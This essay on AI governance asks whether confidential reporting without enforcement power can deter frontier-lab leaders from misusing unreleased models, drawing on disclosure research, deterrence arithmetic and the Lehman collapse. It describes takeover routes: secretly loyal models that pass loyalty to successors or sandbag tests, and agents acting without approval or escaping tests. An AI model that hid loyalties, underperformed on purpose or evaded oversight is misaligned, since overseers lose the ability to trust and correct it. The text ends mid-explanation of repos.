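# Whether transparency without enforcement power can check misuse of unreleased frontier AI

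## Unreleased models and how a lab's leaders could misuse them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, commonly called labs, build these models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. A lab's staff often work with a new model for weeks or months before customers can buy access to it, and some models never reach customers. Several recent laws, including California's, require labs to tell a public authority something about this internal use, but few of those laws let anyone order labs to stop it.

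Suppose an official at such an authority reads in a confidential report that a lab's chief executive has taken an unreleased model for a private project. Nobody else at the company is allowed to see the project, it uses a large share of the company's computing power, and the fragments staff have glimpsed look like a plan to break into a competitor's systems. The official can ask the company a question or tell a superior, but perhaps nobody at the agency has the power to make the chief executive stop.

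This official receives regulatory reporting, which is information a company or its staff give in confidence to a public authority. Public disclosure is information anyone can read, such as the risk reports labs post on their websites. Enforcement power is legal authority to compel, stop or punish conduct. An agency can receive a great deal of information about conduct without having enforcement power over it. The question is whether exposure alone restrains lab leadership, meaning the few executives and senior staff who decide what a lab does with its models and computing power.

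### How internal use differs from release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment, in which a system already performs tasks and produces value, from development, in which it is still being built. A model may be deployed internally for a month before release, or for its whole working life.

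Safeguards are the most obvious difference. Before release, a lab trains a model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters. Kwon and Casper write that labs often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Researchers get more out of these versions, and the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. The performance gap between a guarded and an unguarded model can be large. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so customers get roughly the older model's performance on such tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, which has more restricted access, scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Google announced a similar arrangement for Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Its internal teams and a set of trusted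 outside defenders would get the model without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*.

Internal systems also have wider permissions. They may be allowed to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers. Staff can also rewrite an internal system's standing instructions. Kwon and Casper note that an employee with the right access could redirect such a system toward harmful goals, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. They have an ordinary insider in mind, but a chief executive is also an insider, and few employees can refuse one.

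An internal model can also change more often than a released one. Customers want stable versions, and each version's release is a date at which someone can test the product. Staff can retrain an internal model on private data and connect it to other tools every week, so an assessment from March may be out of date by May.

The last difference is the absence of outsiders. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers and competitors examine it, and journalists write about it. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, and regulators cannot find out on their own which systems exist or how staff use them. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 includes two examples of what can happen inside a company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger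 thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) with access to sensitive resources. Neither example is evidence that leaders abused a model, but both show how much the public depends on a company to report such things.

### What the labs kept to themselves in 2026

The clearest example is "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic described in its report of 14 August 2026 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer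 registered increases in capability. A regulator who received the report would have learned that a stronger model existed and that Anthropic was unsure how much stronger it was.

The gap between Google's internal and public models closed and then reopened. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts. In October, Google opened Argon to consumers and businesses. Two weeks later it announced a stronger successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which its own teams had already watched run for days on hard engineering problems. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that outside access that week was limited to a select group of security experts.

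Exclusive use of a new model seems to be valuable to a lab even when it lasts only weeks. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September 2026 that the model GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". His team had brought some plans forward by about six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him and describes the leading labs as living for a while in the future. This is ordinary, unobjectionable competition, but the same advantage would be available to a lab's leaders if they chose to misuse the model.

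By November, staff at the labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between what AI can do and what humans can control. Anonymous worry is weak evidence of any particular capability, and OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month. Still, if labs kept dangerous models internal, the fewest people would be watching the most powerful systems. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release*, 2026).

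### Three routes to power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, is the most detailed account of what leaders could do with such a model. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Forethought stressed that the systems of the time fell far short of this. The paper identifies three risk factors.

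One risk is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. AI workers could remove that need. In Forethought's example, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical but legal instructions, such as building a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models.

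The second risk factor is secret loyalty, which means that someone has trained a model to covertly serve one person or group. In 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed in a prominent model, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was crude. But an executive who controls automated AI researchers can have them do the work without involving any human colleague. The compromised model then helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, and a later model that inherits it may eventually run inside a ministry or an army. Auditors might miss the loyalty because their own AI tools are weaker than the lab's, or because the lab withholds the training data and the model's internals.

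The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, can arise even if no government adopts the lab's systems. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and fewer people within each company might have unrestricted use of its best model. Forethought expects labs to limit employees' access as capabilities grow more dangerous, while a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and direct extra computing power to a favoured project. The leader could also hide how capable the model is, in the extreme case by instructing a secretly loyal model to underperform on tests. This situation is the closest to the one in the official's confidential report.

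These three risks also reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI workers can insert secret loyalties into other models, and secretly loyal models can help their principal fully while giving everyone else less help.

How seriously to take this risk depends on the route. Forethought invented the coup scenarios as illustrations, and the first two routes lead to a coup only if governments or armies hand real authority to AI systems. Exclusive access requires less, and the labs have moved some way toward its preconditions. According to figures that Liberty cites, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. That ratio measures how much work agents do, not whom they obey. But if agents come to do most of the work, a leader with a harmful project would have fewer colleagues to persuade and fewer who might report it.

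Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry on economic grounds. A lab that automates its own research may pull further ahead of its rivals, which would give it a reason to release less. They don't cover most kinds of misuse, but in one of their two main scenarios, power accumulates without outsiders detecting it and disrupts democratic institutions.

### Misuse short of a coup

Misuse by leadership is the deliberate use of a model, by those who control it, to gain power or advantage by illegitimate means. It includes much more than overthrowing a state. A leader might use an unreleased model to manipulate a market, lobby covertly or spy on rivals. Forethought mentions two related possibilities, that a leading lab could lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their projects. The other examples here are inferred from what the models can do. A model that finds flaws in a company's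 own software could also find them in a competitor's, and one that writes persuasive text could produce a campaign for a hidden sponsor or spread rumours timed to the leader's trades.

Abuses on this scale would need much less capable AI than a coup, and they may also be harder to recognise. Forethought observes that some misuse differs only in degree from lawful activity, and gives lobbying as an example. Searching for a vulnerability looks much the same whether one means to patch it or exploit it, and a pattern of misuse may emerge only over many sessions. A periodic summary for a regulator could truthfully describe all of this as "policy research" and "security testing".

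### Misuse by leaders and models that act on their own

Labs publish more about models acting against their developers' wishes than about leaders misusing them. Anthropic assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model as of April 2026, posed a significant risk of autonomous actions leading to serious harm. Its August report covered misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists these three and notes that the list is not exhaustive. Misuse by the company's own leaders has no separate heading.

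The distinction between misalignment and misuse by leaders matters because the usual remedies assume that the person in charge means well. If a model escapes its test environment, the chief executive normally wants to know about it and stop it, so monitoring and an internal power to halt the work serve the chief executive's interest. If the chief executive ordered the misuse, the warning goes to the person who caused the problem. A test for misalignment could also find nothing wrong, because the model may be doing just what its user asked. Secret loyalty belongs partly to both categories, since a secretly loyal model deceives the company while obeying one person in it.

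None of the works named above documents a case in which a lab's leaders misused an unreleased model in this way. The incidents of 2026 were different. For instance, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* links unreleased models to the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents acted without their developer's approval. The same article mentions employees who fear that executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety, which is a complaint about priorities rather than an accusation of misuse. The case for concern about leaders therefore rests on analogy with other powerful institutions and on what these incidents show about how little outsiders can see.

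### What transparency should achieve

Forethought argues that transparency helps because it lets more people notice risks, learn about them and intervene. It therefore recommends that labs share what their models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Labs should also share their safeguards, risk assessments and specifications for how each model should behave. Ideally, all of this would be public. Where security or trade secrets prevent that, labs should still give the information to a significant number of employees, officials, legislators from every major party and expert bodies. Independent auditors would need deep enough access to verify the information, and protected whistleblowers would serve as a backstop.

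Stix and colleagues propose a narrower measure called targeted transparency. Before deploying a system internally, a lab would give selected staff and government agencies a document on the system's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. They also want each lab to have a board that oversees internal deployment. They address these recommendations to the labs themselves, so the effect would depend heavily on whether the board could overrule the chief executive.

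Information covers the first two parts of Forethought's formula, noticing and learning. Intervening requires more, so Forethought separately recommends that labs and governments distribute decision-making authority over AI development. Its suggestions include strong independent boards, employees who keep their influence after AI could replace them, contracts that let a government veto especially dangerous projects, and rules that require approval before certain developments. It grants that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections, but expects other powerful actors to resist losing their information and their say in decisions. It also thinks that many would-be abusers are opportunists who would not act without an easy opening.

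Some of these suggestions would help the official with the confidential report more than others. An independent board might act if the official can reach it and its members do not owe their seats to the chief executive. A veto in a procurement contract works best for a model the government is buying, but a lab that keeps its strongest model to itself is not selling it. A rule requiring approval would work for that model too, provided that the rule covers internal use and the agency can refuse approval.

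## The sunlight theory: how disclosure is supposed to restrain the powerful

Sunlight theory is the claim that exposure by itself restrains powerful actors. If it holds for AI labs, an official who receives a lab's confidential report hardly needs the power to give orders, because the chief executive will behave better knowing that an outsider can see. The name comes from the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1913 that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". People tend to quote the line without the rest of the article, where Brandeis asked for much more than exposure and set out who should see what and what they would then do.

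### What Brandeis wanted people to see

In 1913 Americans used the name "Money Trust" for a small group of New York investment bankers, centred on J. P. Morgan's firm, who controlled a large share of the country's capital. The Pujo Committee of the House of Representatives had just investigated them. Brandeis (1913) welcomed its findings in a chapter of *Other People's Money*, which Harper's Weekly also printed on 20 December 1913 as *What Publicity Can Do*. He called the committee's survey of the bankers' power "a necessary first step", but the bankers still had their wealth, their seats on company boards and their control of other people's savings. Brandeis wanted to stop each source of their power and to make publicity a continuous remedy, where the committee had used it only once.

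Brandeis's own proposal dealt with bankers' fees. Companies that wanted to sell new shares or bonds usually went through investment bankers, who kept a commission that buyers never saw. The syndicate, or temporary group of bankers, that promoted the Steel Trust took securities yielding $62.5 million in cash for a few weeks' work, including $12.5 million for Morgan's firm as manager. Brandeis wanted every circular and advertisement to state in large type how much the bankers earned and which firms shared in it. The names mattered because a buyer's trusted adviser might be among them. He retold a banker's story about the president of a leading local bank, who received $10,000 of stock so that he would not shrug his shoulders when asked about the company.

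Investors who thought a commission excessive could then refuse to buy. Most buyers were small investors whom the bankers did not control. Because bankers needed these buyers, Brandeis expected commissions to settle at a reasonable level without a law to fix them. He called such a refusal a strike of capital and believed he had seen one in London that spring, when the public took only about 10 per cent of nine issues worth $135.8 million. His evidence was a newspaper's explanation of a poor season, but money was also tight, so it proves little about commissions.

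He wrote that filing the same facts with the Commissioner of Corporations, or with a score of other officials, "will not suffice". He compared this to a food law under which manufacturers file their list of ingredients with a government department instead of printing it on the label. Britain had tried something similar, and he thought its act had largely failed, partly because companies filed their statements only with a public official and partly because investors could waive the requirement.

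Brandeis, the writer whom advocates of disclosure quote most often, thought little of regulatory reporting. His alternative does not carry over to internal AI models either, because nobody buys an unreleased model and so no customer can refuse it. But he was objecting to officials who merely keep files, which is different from reporting to an office that can investigate. He discussed without hostility a proposal to let the Interstate Commerce Commission supervise railway securities with full powers of investigation, and said that it might be wise.

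### How information changes conduct

Franklin Roosevelt echoed Brandeis when he championed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and American legislators have since written scores of disclosure rules for other industries. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined fifteen American disclosure policies and three international ones. They say they began as sceptics and ended as pragmatists, because some of the policies were costly failures and others clearly worked.

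They explain the difference mainly through what they call the action cycle, which links the organisations that must disclose with the people who use the information. A law compels a company to publish something. Users notice it, understand it and change what they do, for example by buying another product or selling their shares. The company then has to notice the change, work out why it happened and alter its own practices. The cycle can break at any of these steps. Managers who expect an angry reaction also sometimes improve their practices before anyone has reacted.

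A disclosure rule may change behaviour and still fail. Fung and colleagues illustrate this with nutrition labels on biscuits. If shoppers ignore the label, the policy has no effect. If they switch to biscuits with less sugar and more saturated fat, it has an effect, but their risk of heart disease is no lower. The policy is effective only if shoppers end up with healthier diets. An AI reporting rule could also change behaviour without helping, for instance if labs responded by writing blander internal documents.

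Whether users act on disclosed information depends on its value to them, whether it arrives when and where they make decisions, and whether they can understand it. American rules on labelling hazardous chemicals at work had little impact, partly because many workers find it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to buy different chemicals. Notices of plant closures are easy to read, but they come only 60 days ahead, which Fung and colleagues judge too late to help workers much.

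Companies are selective in the same way. A polluter may cut its emissions after bad publicity, embarrassing demonstrations or discontent among its own staff. It is unlikely to cut them when some of the neighbours move away, since their departure does it no harm. An official who reads about the chief executive's private project, worries about it and files the report away puts about as little pressure on the company as those neighbours do.

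Fung and colleagues also say disclosure is the wrong instrument in some cases, such as when society cannot accept uneven results. Congress could have required labels on leaded petrol and left the choice to drivers and petrol stations. It banned leaded petrol instead, because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children and legislators would not leave some communities more exposed than others. Misuse of a frontier model looks more like the lead case, because if reporting restrains the leaders of four labs but not the fifth, the public gets less than four fifths of the benefit.

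### Who imposed the cost in practice

The strongest evidence that publicity changes how companies behave comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with penalties of $40,000 or more. Because OSHA did not announce the policy, an employer with a penalty of $41,000 was much like one with a penalty of $39,000, except that the local paper was more likely to write about it. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) treated the side of the cutoff an employer fell on as close to random, and found that other workplaces complied substantially better after a press release and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the improvement that followed a single press release. In slides under the same title, Johnson (2022) reported that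 similar employers within 50 kilometres improved three quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

The threat of costly responses from workers seems to have led employers to comply, as Johnson concludes. The effect was larger where local newspapers were robust and much larger where unions were strong, which is hard to explain by embarrassment alone. An American Economic Association summary adds that the decline of unions and local news might weaken the method.

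The evidence on drinking water is harder to interpret. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. A 1998 federal rule required utilities to report to customers on contaminants every year, and the larger utilities had to mail the report. As a result, total violations at the larger utilities fell by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent. Households cannot buy tap water from another supplier, so lost sales cannot explain this. Complaints and local politics are the most likely sources of pressure, though violation counts do not show who complained. Fung and colleagues criticise the water reports for using confusing measures that readers cannot compare. If they are right, managers may have responded more to fear of what customers would think than to anything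 customers did.

Restaurant grades were long the favourite example of how disclosure works. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter from A to C showing the result of their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. Diners put pressure on restaurants by choosing where to eat. Fung and colleagues, who relied on this early research, report that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C.

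The finding about illness has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using better hospital data and new data on reported illnesses. A very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall there anyway. When they ran the same test on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. In Fung and colleagues' terms, grading may have had an effect without being effective, since diners may well have changed where they ate, but it is now doubtful that fewer of them fell ill as a result.

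In all of these cases, an agency with legal powers backed the disclosure. OSHA had already fined the employers it named, so neighbouring employers also learned from each press release that OSHA issues large fines. The Los Angeles grades depended on health inspectors, and Massachusetts utilities were under binding limits on contaminants before anyone mailed a report about them. The studies therefore provide good evidence of what publicity adds to enforcement, but little evidence of what it does alone. The added effect can be large, equivalent to 210 inspections in the OSHA case.

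### Answers and consequences

Jonathan Fox, a political scientist who works on accountability, distinguishes clear from opaque transparency in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007). Clear transparency gives people reliable information about how an institution behaves. Transparency is opaque when the information released is unreliable, is public only in name, or does not reveal how the institution makes decisions or what results they have. Fox also separates soft accountability, where the powerful have to explain themselves, from hard accountability, where they may also face sanctions.

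American farm subsidies show that transparency can improve without any improvement in accountability. The data were ostensibly public, but a watchdog group had to invest heavily before ordinary people could use them. The group succeeded and drew impressive press coverage, but government payments to large agribusiness companies then went up. The watchdog had turned what Fox calls opaque transparency into clear transparency, but nobody with the power to cut the payments had done so.

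A lab that files a summary on time but describes its chief executive's project as "policy research" has given the official opaque transparency. If the official can demand an explanation and the lab has to supply one, that is soft accountability. Fox most values bodies that can look beyond existing records and investigate for themselves, because otherwise a lab can answer every question from the documents it chose to write. Even those bodies need someone, inside or outside government, who can impose consequences for what they find.

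Shame is the one consequence of disclosure that seems to need no institution to impose it. But Fox warns in the abstract of *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* that "the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure". If a report is confidential, the public does not see it, so shame can work only if the chief executive feels it in front of one civil servant.

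### Five conditions, and a confidential report

Fox (2023), in *Rethinking 'What Counts' as Accountability*, went on to look for the missing links between transparency and accountability. The cases so far suggest five. Disclosure restrains a powerful actor when:

1. the information is accurate;
2. it reaches someone who can interpret it;
3. that someone can impose a cost;
4. the cost outweighs the gain;
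5. the cost falls in time.

A confidential report on internal deployment can fall short on every one of them.

Accuracy is hard to ensure because organisations write these reports about themselves. Fung and colleagues found that organisations almost always resist revealing the risks they create, and that nobody knew how accurate American data on toxic pollution were, because no one audited them systematically. Enron, an energy trader that collapsed in 2001, had reported under the country's oldest and most trusted disclosure system while, according to prosecutors, its executives hid huge losses. Congress responded with prison terms of up to 25 years for securities fraud and made chief executives certify their financial reports. Similar penalties for false reports about AI would help only if someone could discover the falsehood, and an unreleased model has no outside users to contradict the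 company. Honest compliance staff could also leave a project out of the report because the chief executive had not told them about it.

Even a true report can be hard to interpret. Few citizens could make sense of the raw figures on toxic chemicals, so environmental groups and plant managers did it for them. Confidentiality shuts out most such helpers, so the official has to judge largely alone whether a project's share of computing power is unusual and what "security testing" covers. Anthropic itself was unsure how strong Model 2 was, and a reader with less information is unlikely to be surer. The official could consult outside experts, but some of them may hope for a job or a research grant from the lab, which would give them the same reason as Brandeis's bank president not to shrug their shoulders.

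An official who receives a confidential report can question the company and warn a superior, but any further pressure has to come from the agency. Anyone could act on a public report, including journalists, investors and the lab's own engineers. This is a reason to think that regulatory reporting needs enforcement power more than public disclosure does. Legislators have good grounds for keeping reports to regulators secret, since they may describe how to misuse a model or contain trade secrets, but secrecy excludes the people Brandeis relied on to act on disclosures.

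Even when an agency can impose penalties, they may be too small to matter. A fine for a late or incomplete filing does little to deter a company that values a few months of exclusive access to a new model as highly as OpenAI's Codex team valued GPT-6 Astra. It may not deter the chief executive at all if the company pays it.

Disclosure can fail because of timing alone. Fung and colleagues point out that carmakers could not respond quickly to poor safety ratings, because designing a car takes three or four years. With AI, the delay is more likely to be on the agency's side. If a lab reports every three months and the chief executive's three-week project begins the day after one report closes, the official first reads about it some ten weeks after it has ended.

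All five conditions must hold together, so moderate reliability in each is not enough. If each held independently four times out of five, all five would hold about one time in three. A determined leader can lower those odds further, since someone who can falsify a report can probably also delay it and choose who interprets it. But leaders do not know exactly which conditions hold, so the possibility that the agency is more capable than it looks might deter an opportunist of the kind Forethought describes.

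### Detection, response and sanction

The two conditions about cost can be written as a formula. Let d be the chance that someone detects the misuse, r the chance that anyone responds once they have detected it, S the size of the sanction and G the gain to the leader. The leader can expect to pay d × r × S on average, so the prospect deters only if

d × r × S > G.

If misuse carries a $100 million sanction, has a 0.5 chance of being detected and, once detected, has a 0.1 chance of drawing a response, the expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $5 million. A new reporting law that raises the chance of detection to 0.9 would increase the expected sanction to $9 million. If the legislature instead raises the chance of a response to 0.5, the expected sanction is $25 million. Both reforms add 0.4 to one of the probabilities, but the first adds $4 million to the expected sanction and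 the second adds $20 million.

Any improvement in detection is multiplied by r, the chance of a response. When nobody can respond, r is zero and even perfect detection deters no one. When r is small but positive, better detection still does some good. If it raised the expected sanction from $5 million to $9 million, it would deter a leader who expects to make $8 million by spreading rumours timed to stock trades. It would not deter a theft of something worth $20 million from a rival, which only a higher chance of a response would prevent.

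Improving response is not always more valuable than improving detection. If detection were at 0.1 and response at 0.5, a legislature should focus on improving detection. For internal deployment, both are low. Reporting laws raise d but leave r mostly unchanged, so their full value depends on a later reform to raise r, which may not come.

The formula assumes that the leader knows the odds and weighs the average outcome, but real executives may be overconfident. S should count only what the person deciding will feel, so a $100 million fine on a company may add far less than $100 million to S. S also includes sanctions from outside the state, such as key engineers leaving or investors withdrawing, and r then includes the chance that they act.

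### "After Detection—What?"

Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains by cheating. The debate at the time was mostly about how to detect secret nuclear tests. In a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?", Iklé wrote that a state will not be deterred "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

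An AI lab could plausibly do each of these things. It could discourage a response by warning ministers that a halt would hand the lead to a foreign competitor. It could circumvent one by moving the work to a data centre in another country, or absorb a fine as a cost of doing business. A leader who can do any of these lowers r or S, and a better report will not raise them again.

Iklé thought public opinion was impotent, partly because "memory is so short". He expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also saw that punishment burdens the punisher, so states that want to deter cheating must show beforehand that they will accept heavier defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race. A government that wants to restrain its leading lab has a milder version of the same problem, because the lab's leaders know that a halt would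 also interrupt work the government values.

Roberts found that the machinery for arms control compliance had grown enormously by 2001, with more than thirty American commitments and several inspection bodies, but doubts about evidence had grown too. Allies often disputed American claims that a state had cheated, and Roberts suspected that they found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to commit to punishing that state. An AI agency with a worrying report could expect other parts of government to respond the same way. Demanding more certainty is a respectable way to avoid a decision, and few people could check whether the demand was reasonable because the evidence would come from a confidential document.

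Iklé's most useful distinction is between restorative and punitive measures. A restorative measure returns the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement, so the cheat risks nothing. He gains if nobody notices and is back where he began if somebody does. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive measure leaves the cheat worse off than if he had complied. An order to stop using a model for a private project and return the computing power to other teams is restorative. Such an order may prevent harm, and that is reason enough to want it, but it gives a leader nothing to fear in advance.

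### When success puts a leader beyond punishment

The argument so far assumes that someone can still punish the misuse after it has succeeded. That is reasonable for insider trading or industrial espionage, but not for the coups that Forethought describes, in which a successful leader could dismiss the prosecutors, or for lesser schemes that leave an executive too powerful or too useful to punish. Only intervention before the scheme succeeds can restrain such a leader.

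Let q be the chance that someone stops the attempt in time, W the value of success to the leader and L the loss if stopped. The attempt is worth (1 − q) × W − q × L on average. It is a bad bet when this is negative, which happens when

q > W / (W + L).

If a successful attempt gains 10 and a failed one loses 5, then q, the probability that an attempt is stopped, must exceed 10/15, or two thirds, to deter it. An agency that stopped half of all such attempts would have an admirable record by the standards of most law enforcement, but an attempt would still be worth making.

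Under Iklé's restorative measure, L is zero, so the threshold is W/W, or 1, and only certain interception deters. Punishing the attempt lowers the threshold. If L is 20 instead of 5, the leader should hold back once q exceeds one third. But punishment is limited because a person has only one career, one fortune and one lifetime to lose, while the prize may be very large. If W is 100 and L is 5, the chance of being stopped would have to exceed 95 per cent.

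Someone must detect misuse and then act on it before it succeeds, and transparency can raise q only by improving detection. If the chance of a timely response is one half, even perfect detection gives a q of one half, so no reporting law could raise q to the two thirds in the first example. If the chance of detection is 0.9, the chance of a timely response would have to be about three quarters for q to reach two thirds.

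The calculation is more hopeful when it includes the number of steps in a large scheme. A leader planning a takeover has to train a model, hide it from colleagues, deploy it and use it, and someone may intervene at each stage. With four stages and a one-in-four chance of being stopped at each, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. That puts q at 68 per cent, just above two thirds. Modest checks can thus add up to a strong deterrent if they are independent of one another. Four checks by different people with different sources of information may come close to being independent. If the same office makes all four, each time using a report the company wrote, whatever fooled it at the first stage will probably fool it at the others.

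## Financial supervision: regulators who had the facts

Banks and brokers have sent confidential reports to American regulators for decades, so financial failures can show what officials do with them. Investigators looked closely at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, Bernard Madoff's fraud, which ended the same year, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In each case the regulator had learned of serious problems long before the end.

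### Lehman Brothers and voluntary supervision

At the investment bank Lehman, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had legal power over the subsidiary that dealt with customers but not over the holding company at the top of the group. Cox (2010), who chaired the SEC during the crisis, told Congress that Lehman had more than 200 significant subsidiaries and that the SEC was not the statutory regulator of 193 of them. Those 193 included some of the riskiest businesses.

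In 2004 the SEC tried to fill this gap with the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. The European Union intended to supervise global financial firms that had no equivalent supervisor at home, so Lehman and the four other big investment banks signed up. Each agreed to send the SEC regular data on its finances and risks and to maintain internal risk controls. Each also acknowledged in writing that the SEC could impose further conditions if the bank materially broke these promises. A bank could leave the programme at any time, but it would then have faced European supervision.

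After Lehman's bankruptcy, Anton Valukas, the court's examiner, went through about 35 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 people. His statement to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), summarised what the SEC had known. Lehman had told the SEC that its limit on total risk was a "binding constraint" that it could not exceed under any circumstances. In May 2007 it nevertheless agreed to its largest single investment, in the property company Archstone, knowing that the deal would break the limit, and then raised the limit.

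In October 2007 SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20 per cent over the limit it had just raised. They asked whether the right people inside Lehman knew about the breach and took no further action. They also knew that Lehman left commercial property out of its stress tests, which estimate how much a firm would lose in a crisis. The tests Lehman shared with the SEC always showed losses below $4 billion. When Lehman added the missing assets as an experiment, one test showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion.

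After Bear Stearns, a smaller rival, nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed teams inside Lehman. In June the SEC learned that Lehman had deposited $2 billion with Citibank to keep Citibank processing its trades. Lehman could not realistically withdraw this money, but counted it in its liquidity pool, the reserve of cash and easily sold assets that it reported to investors. SEC staff thought this was improper, but they neither made Lehman correct the figure nor asked whether it had other deposits like this. Lehman had a similar deposit of $5 billion at JPMorgan. On 10 September Lehman announced a pool of about $41 billion. Two days later it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash, and on 15 September it filed for bankruptcy.

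Valukas summed up the agencies' conduct: "They monitored. But no agency regulated." Officials disagreed afterwards about whether the SEC could have done more. Cox argued that no statute let any agency limit the leverage of an investment bank's holding company or raise its capital requirements. Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010) quotes a passage from Valukas's main report in which he wrote much the same about the statutes. But Valukas thought the SEC had authority in practice, because Lehman had accepted the programme's conditions and could not comfortably leave. He noted that the SEC's own lawyers had acknowledged this. Mary Schapiro, Cox's successor, conceded that the SEC could have pushed its authority further, according to Courthouse News, and said that the programme was "never adequately staffed". Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said at the same hearing that it had only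 the "nuclear option" of letting Lehman fail.

An official who is unsure whether they can give an order can still safely ask for more data. The SEC largely did this for a year. In terms of the deterrence formula, this left the chance of a response near zero while the chance of detection rose.

Cox disputed that regulators had been passive. He said the SEC and the Federal Reserve had directed Lehman to raise capital and sell hard-to-sell assets, that Lehman raised about $6 billion in June 2008, and that deteriorating markets prevented it from doing more. That may be right about the summer of 2008, but it is a weaker defence of how regulators acted in October 2007, eleven months before Lehman failed, when its limits already did little to constrain it. Valukas claimed only that regulation "might have altered the outcome", since Lehman failed for many reasons.

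### Repo 105

The SEC did not know that, at least twice a year, Lehman removed tens of billions of dollars of debt from its published accounts for about a week. The *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) devotes a volume to this practice, which Lehman called Repo 105.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets, $960 million of debt and $40 million of equity, which is the owners' stake. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 25. The higher a bank's leverage, the smaller the percentage loss on its assets that would wipe out its equity.

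The bank can borrow through a repurchase agreement, or repo. It hands over securities as collateral for cash and agrees to repay the cash and take the securities back on a set date. In an ordinary repo, the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the loan appears as a debt. If the bank uses the cash to pay off other debts, its leverage is unchanged.

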